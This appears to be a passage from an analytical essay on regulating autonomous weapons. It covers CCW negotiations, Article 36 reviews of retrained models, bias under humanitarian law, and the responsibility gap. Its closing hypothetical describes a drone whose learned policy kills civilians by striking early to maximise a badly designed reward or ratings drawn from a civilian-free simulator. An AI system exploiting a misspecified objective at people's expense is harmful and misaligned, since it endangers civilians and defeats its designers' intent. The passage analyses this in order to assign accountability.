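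Russia told the same preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States had objected to treating "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a legal standard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Turkey did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding treaty. Britain and China took less definite positions, and both supported a new mandate that every member could accept.

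Russia is right that the law of war applies to weapons whose behaviour is learned. But the existing rules do not specify how much retraining requires a new legal review, or which records a developer must keep. States could usefully agree on these points without banning anything new.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the November conference weakened its mandate. A clear majority first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of the last day, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the conference finally decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) confirms that the agreement leaves open whether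 future measures will be binding.

Løvold favours a treaty and argues that states will now have to pursue one outside the CCW. States produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines this way after CCW members could not agree on one. Such a treaty could be stronger, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia probably would not.

*Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) gives reason to doubt that another round of talks in the CCW will produce more. Geith found that several great powers consistently oppose new rules, while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence. Together, these patterns make it harder for states to trade concessions gradually, as consensus rules normally encourage them to do.

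### Article 36 and the weapon that changes

Most states already have a duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Ukraine pointed out in Geneva that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some members have none. Article 36 also leaves each state to judge its own weapons and does not require it to publish the results.

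A lawyer who reviews an artillery shell can examine its design and test results, and expect next year's shells to behave the same way. The lawyer can learn much less from the design of a weapon whose behaviour was learned, because two drones with identical motors, cameras and neural network architectures can attack different things if their developers trained them on different footage. The lawyer has to rely on test results, which apply to only one version of the model.

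Retraining raises the question of when a changed weapon needs another review. Delegates in Geneva debated whether to require one after a "significant", "substantial" or "material" change, though none of these terms specifies how to measure the change. Britain preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons know the term, and in den Bosch adopted it throughout the draft.

Suppose testers have 10,000 images of vehicles, including 100 ambulances. The numbers are invented.

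| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances mistaken for military vehicles | 2 | 20 |
| Other errors | 500 | 400 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.98% | 95.80% |

The new model is slightly more accurate overall, so the change looks minor. But it misidentifies ambulances ten times as often, which would matter much more to a lawyer. Reviewers could therefore decide in advance which errors matter most in law, such as attacks on medical vehicles or surrendering soldiers, and require a new review whenever the rate of any such error rises above a fixed limit.

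Governments are still working out how to conduct such reviews. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises Australia's third expert meeting on the subject. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that the draft's review and testing measures should become legal requirements.

### Bias as a legal problem

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines bias as systematically skewed performance that leads a system to treat people differently without justification, according to characteristics such as race, gender or class. By this definition, a detector that misses tanks in snow is unreliable but not biased.

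They identify three main sources of bias: society, data processing and algorithm development, and the use of the system. For example, analysts might assume that young men near a front line are fighters. Labellers might then build this assumption into thousands of training examples, and an operator might accept the model's alarms about young men more readily than those about other people. Correcting the labels would remove only part of the bias.

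Bruun and Bo (2025) consider the legal consequences in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, also from SIPRI. Bias can affect three duties in particular:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters. A model that learned to associate long objects with weapons may mark farmers who carry tools.
- Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A model that often overlooks children will make that harm look smaller than it is.
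- Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. Once an army knows about a bias, it has to take the bias into account.

To measure bias, testers need information about the people in the test images. They cannot compare error rates for men and women, for example, if nobody recorded which people were men and which were women. Anonymising footage protects the people in it but can make such tests harder.

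### The responsibility-gap argument

Even careful reviewers cannot predict everything a weapon that uses machine learning will do. Two philosophers have argued that, as a result, nobody is responsible for some of its actions.

Andreas Matthias made the general argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004):

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
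2. The makers and operators of conventional machines have that control because people fixed the machine's rules in advance.
3. A learning machine forms and changes its own rules through experience, so neither group can fully predict or control it.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
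2. With an autonomous weapon, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer cannot fairly answer for choices that the machine learned to make and that the programmer could not foresee.
4. The commander cannot fairly answer either, because the orders did not determine the machine's choice.
5. The machine cannot answer because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
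6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias's third premise fits machines that keep learning while in use. Most of the systems described so far stop learning before then, so engineers can test the exact version that will fly. But a fixed policy can still surprise people in a situation they did not test, as happened with the X-62A's pushed turn. Sparrow was also considering a machine far more independent than a drone that searches one valley for one type of vehicle.

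Each of the main replies denies a different premise.

| Reply | Premise it denies | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders answer for the decision to use the weapon | That a commander must determine the machine's particular choice to be responsible for the result | The commander may not know the weapon's weaknesses |
| Developers answer for foreseeable faults | That developers cannot foresee what a machine will learn | Some faults remain unforeseeable, and many people may have contributed to one |
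| States answer for unlawful acts, whether or not any individual is guilty | That the only candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine | A state can pay compensation without anyone accepting blame |

The first reply works because people are often responsible for the risks they take, even when they could not predict the exact outcome. A commander who sends a drone into a valley full of civilian traffic, knowing that nobody has tested it there, cannot excuse the result by saying that the drone chose the lorry. Sparrow would answer that a commander who was told the drone was safe would be punished for bad luck. That objection is fair, but the responsibility may then lie with whoever gave the assurance.

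The second reply is strongest for known kinds of fault. Developers know that labellers make mistakes and that policies exploit badly written rewards, so they have a duty to look for both even though they cannot predict each instance. The remaining gap is smaller than the one Matthias described and consists of faults that reasonable checks would have missed.

State responsibility can apply even there, because it generally does not depend on finding a guilty individual. The expert group's December draft supports all three replies. Under the draft, states and individuals are responsible throughout a weapon's life cycle, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This is a good principle, but it does not establish who should have caught a particular fault.

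Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake rarely leads to a conviction, even when a human pilot makes it. Part of the gap in responsibility that machine learning seems to create therefore already exists in war.

### One strike with three possible causes

In a hypothetical case, an army sends an armed drone to search a valley for two hours and destroy rocket launchers. The drone attacks a lorry carrying water to a village and kills three civilians. The commander approved the area, the time and the type of target, but the drone chose the lorry. It recorded the image, its model version and its confidence that the lorry was a launcher.

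#### A mislabelled image

In the first version, the drone's confidence was 97 percent. Months earlier, a labeller had marked a covered water tanker as a rocket launcher in one frame, and tracking software had copied the label to 300 more frames of the same clip. These frames included most of the tankers in the collection, so the error mattered far more than a single wrong label among millions would.

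The high confidence leads investigators to examine the recognition model. If the developer kept records that trace the data, investigators can find the clip and retrain the model without it to check whether the label was the cause.

The labeller made an ordinary mistake and could not have known how far the software would spread it. The labelling company's managers could have foreseen that an automatic copying tool would multiply errors, and the testers could have foreseen that a valley might contain water tankers. The company could be liable under its contract for skipping checks, and the officials who accepted the data without examining a sample could face discipline.

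#### A badly designed reward

In the second version, the drone was only 45 percent confident that the vehicle was a launcher, but it attacked without taking a closer look. Its policy had been trained in a simulator that gave 10 points for destroying a launcher, deducted 5 for hitting anything else, and deducted 1 for each minute spent searching. A closer look took three minutes and always showed what the vehicle was.

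If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, the expected scores are:

attack now = 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

look first = 10*p* − 3

Attacking immediately earns more than looking first whenever *p* is above 0.4. At 45 percent confidence it earns 1.75 points, compared with 1.5 for looking first, even though the vehicle is more likely to be harmless. If the penalty for a wrong target were 100 points, attacking immediately would earn more only above 97 percent confidence.

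The evidence here is unusually clear. The formula shows how the designers weighed attacking a wrong target against a three-minute delay, and simulation logs would show how often the policy attacked harmless vehicles. The engineer who wrote the formula, or any reviewer who asked to see it, could have foreseen the fault with a few lines of arithmetic.

The developer and the officials who approved the weapon without examining its reward therefore bear the most responsibility. If someone saw the wrongful attacks in the logs and released the policy anyway, the case against that person would be much stronger, and in some legal systems it might be a criminal case.

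#### Misleading human ratings

In the third version, the drone's log again shows 45 percent confidence and no closer look. This time the reward came from a model instead of a formula someone had written. The model had learned from the choices of experienced pilots, who compared 2,000 pairs of simulated attacks. The simulator contained no civilian vehicles, so every target in the clips was a real launcher, a closer look only wasted time, and the pilots sensibly preferred the faster attacks.

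Investigators would have the clips, the pilots' choices and the instructions, if the developer kept them. They would not have the pilots' reasons or a readable formula, but they could show the same pilots new clips that included civilian lorries. If the pilots then preferred a closer look, the fault would lie in the original choice of clips, not in the pilots' judgement.

The pilots could not easily have foreseen the problem, because nobody had told them that the drone would work among civilians. The people who designed the rating exercise could have foreseen it, because they knew what the clips contained and where the army planned to use the drone. If one team chose the clips and another planned the missions, each could claim that it didn't know what the other knew. An official who had to approve the rating exercise as a whole would find it harder to make that claim.

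#### The commander and the state

The commander's responsibility depends on the same facts in all three versions. If the test report included a warning that nobody had tested the drone among civilian lorries, the commander should have kept it out of the valley or had someone confirm each target. A commander who received a misleading report has a good defence for the first strike, but not for sending the drone out again after learning what had happened.

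The state is the easiest party to identify, since its armed forces carried out the attack. But civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. Much would depend on whether the army had taken feasible precautions. The missing label checks, the unread formula and the empty simulator would all be evidence that it had not.

The state and its suppliers would hold most of that evidence. When Turkey joined the September consensus, it put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data sets. The villagers' government might therefore have to rely on the attacking state's own investigation to learn which of the three faults had killed them.
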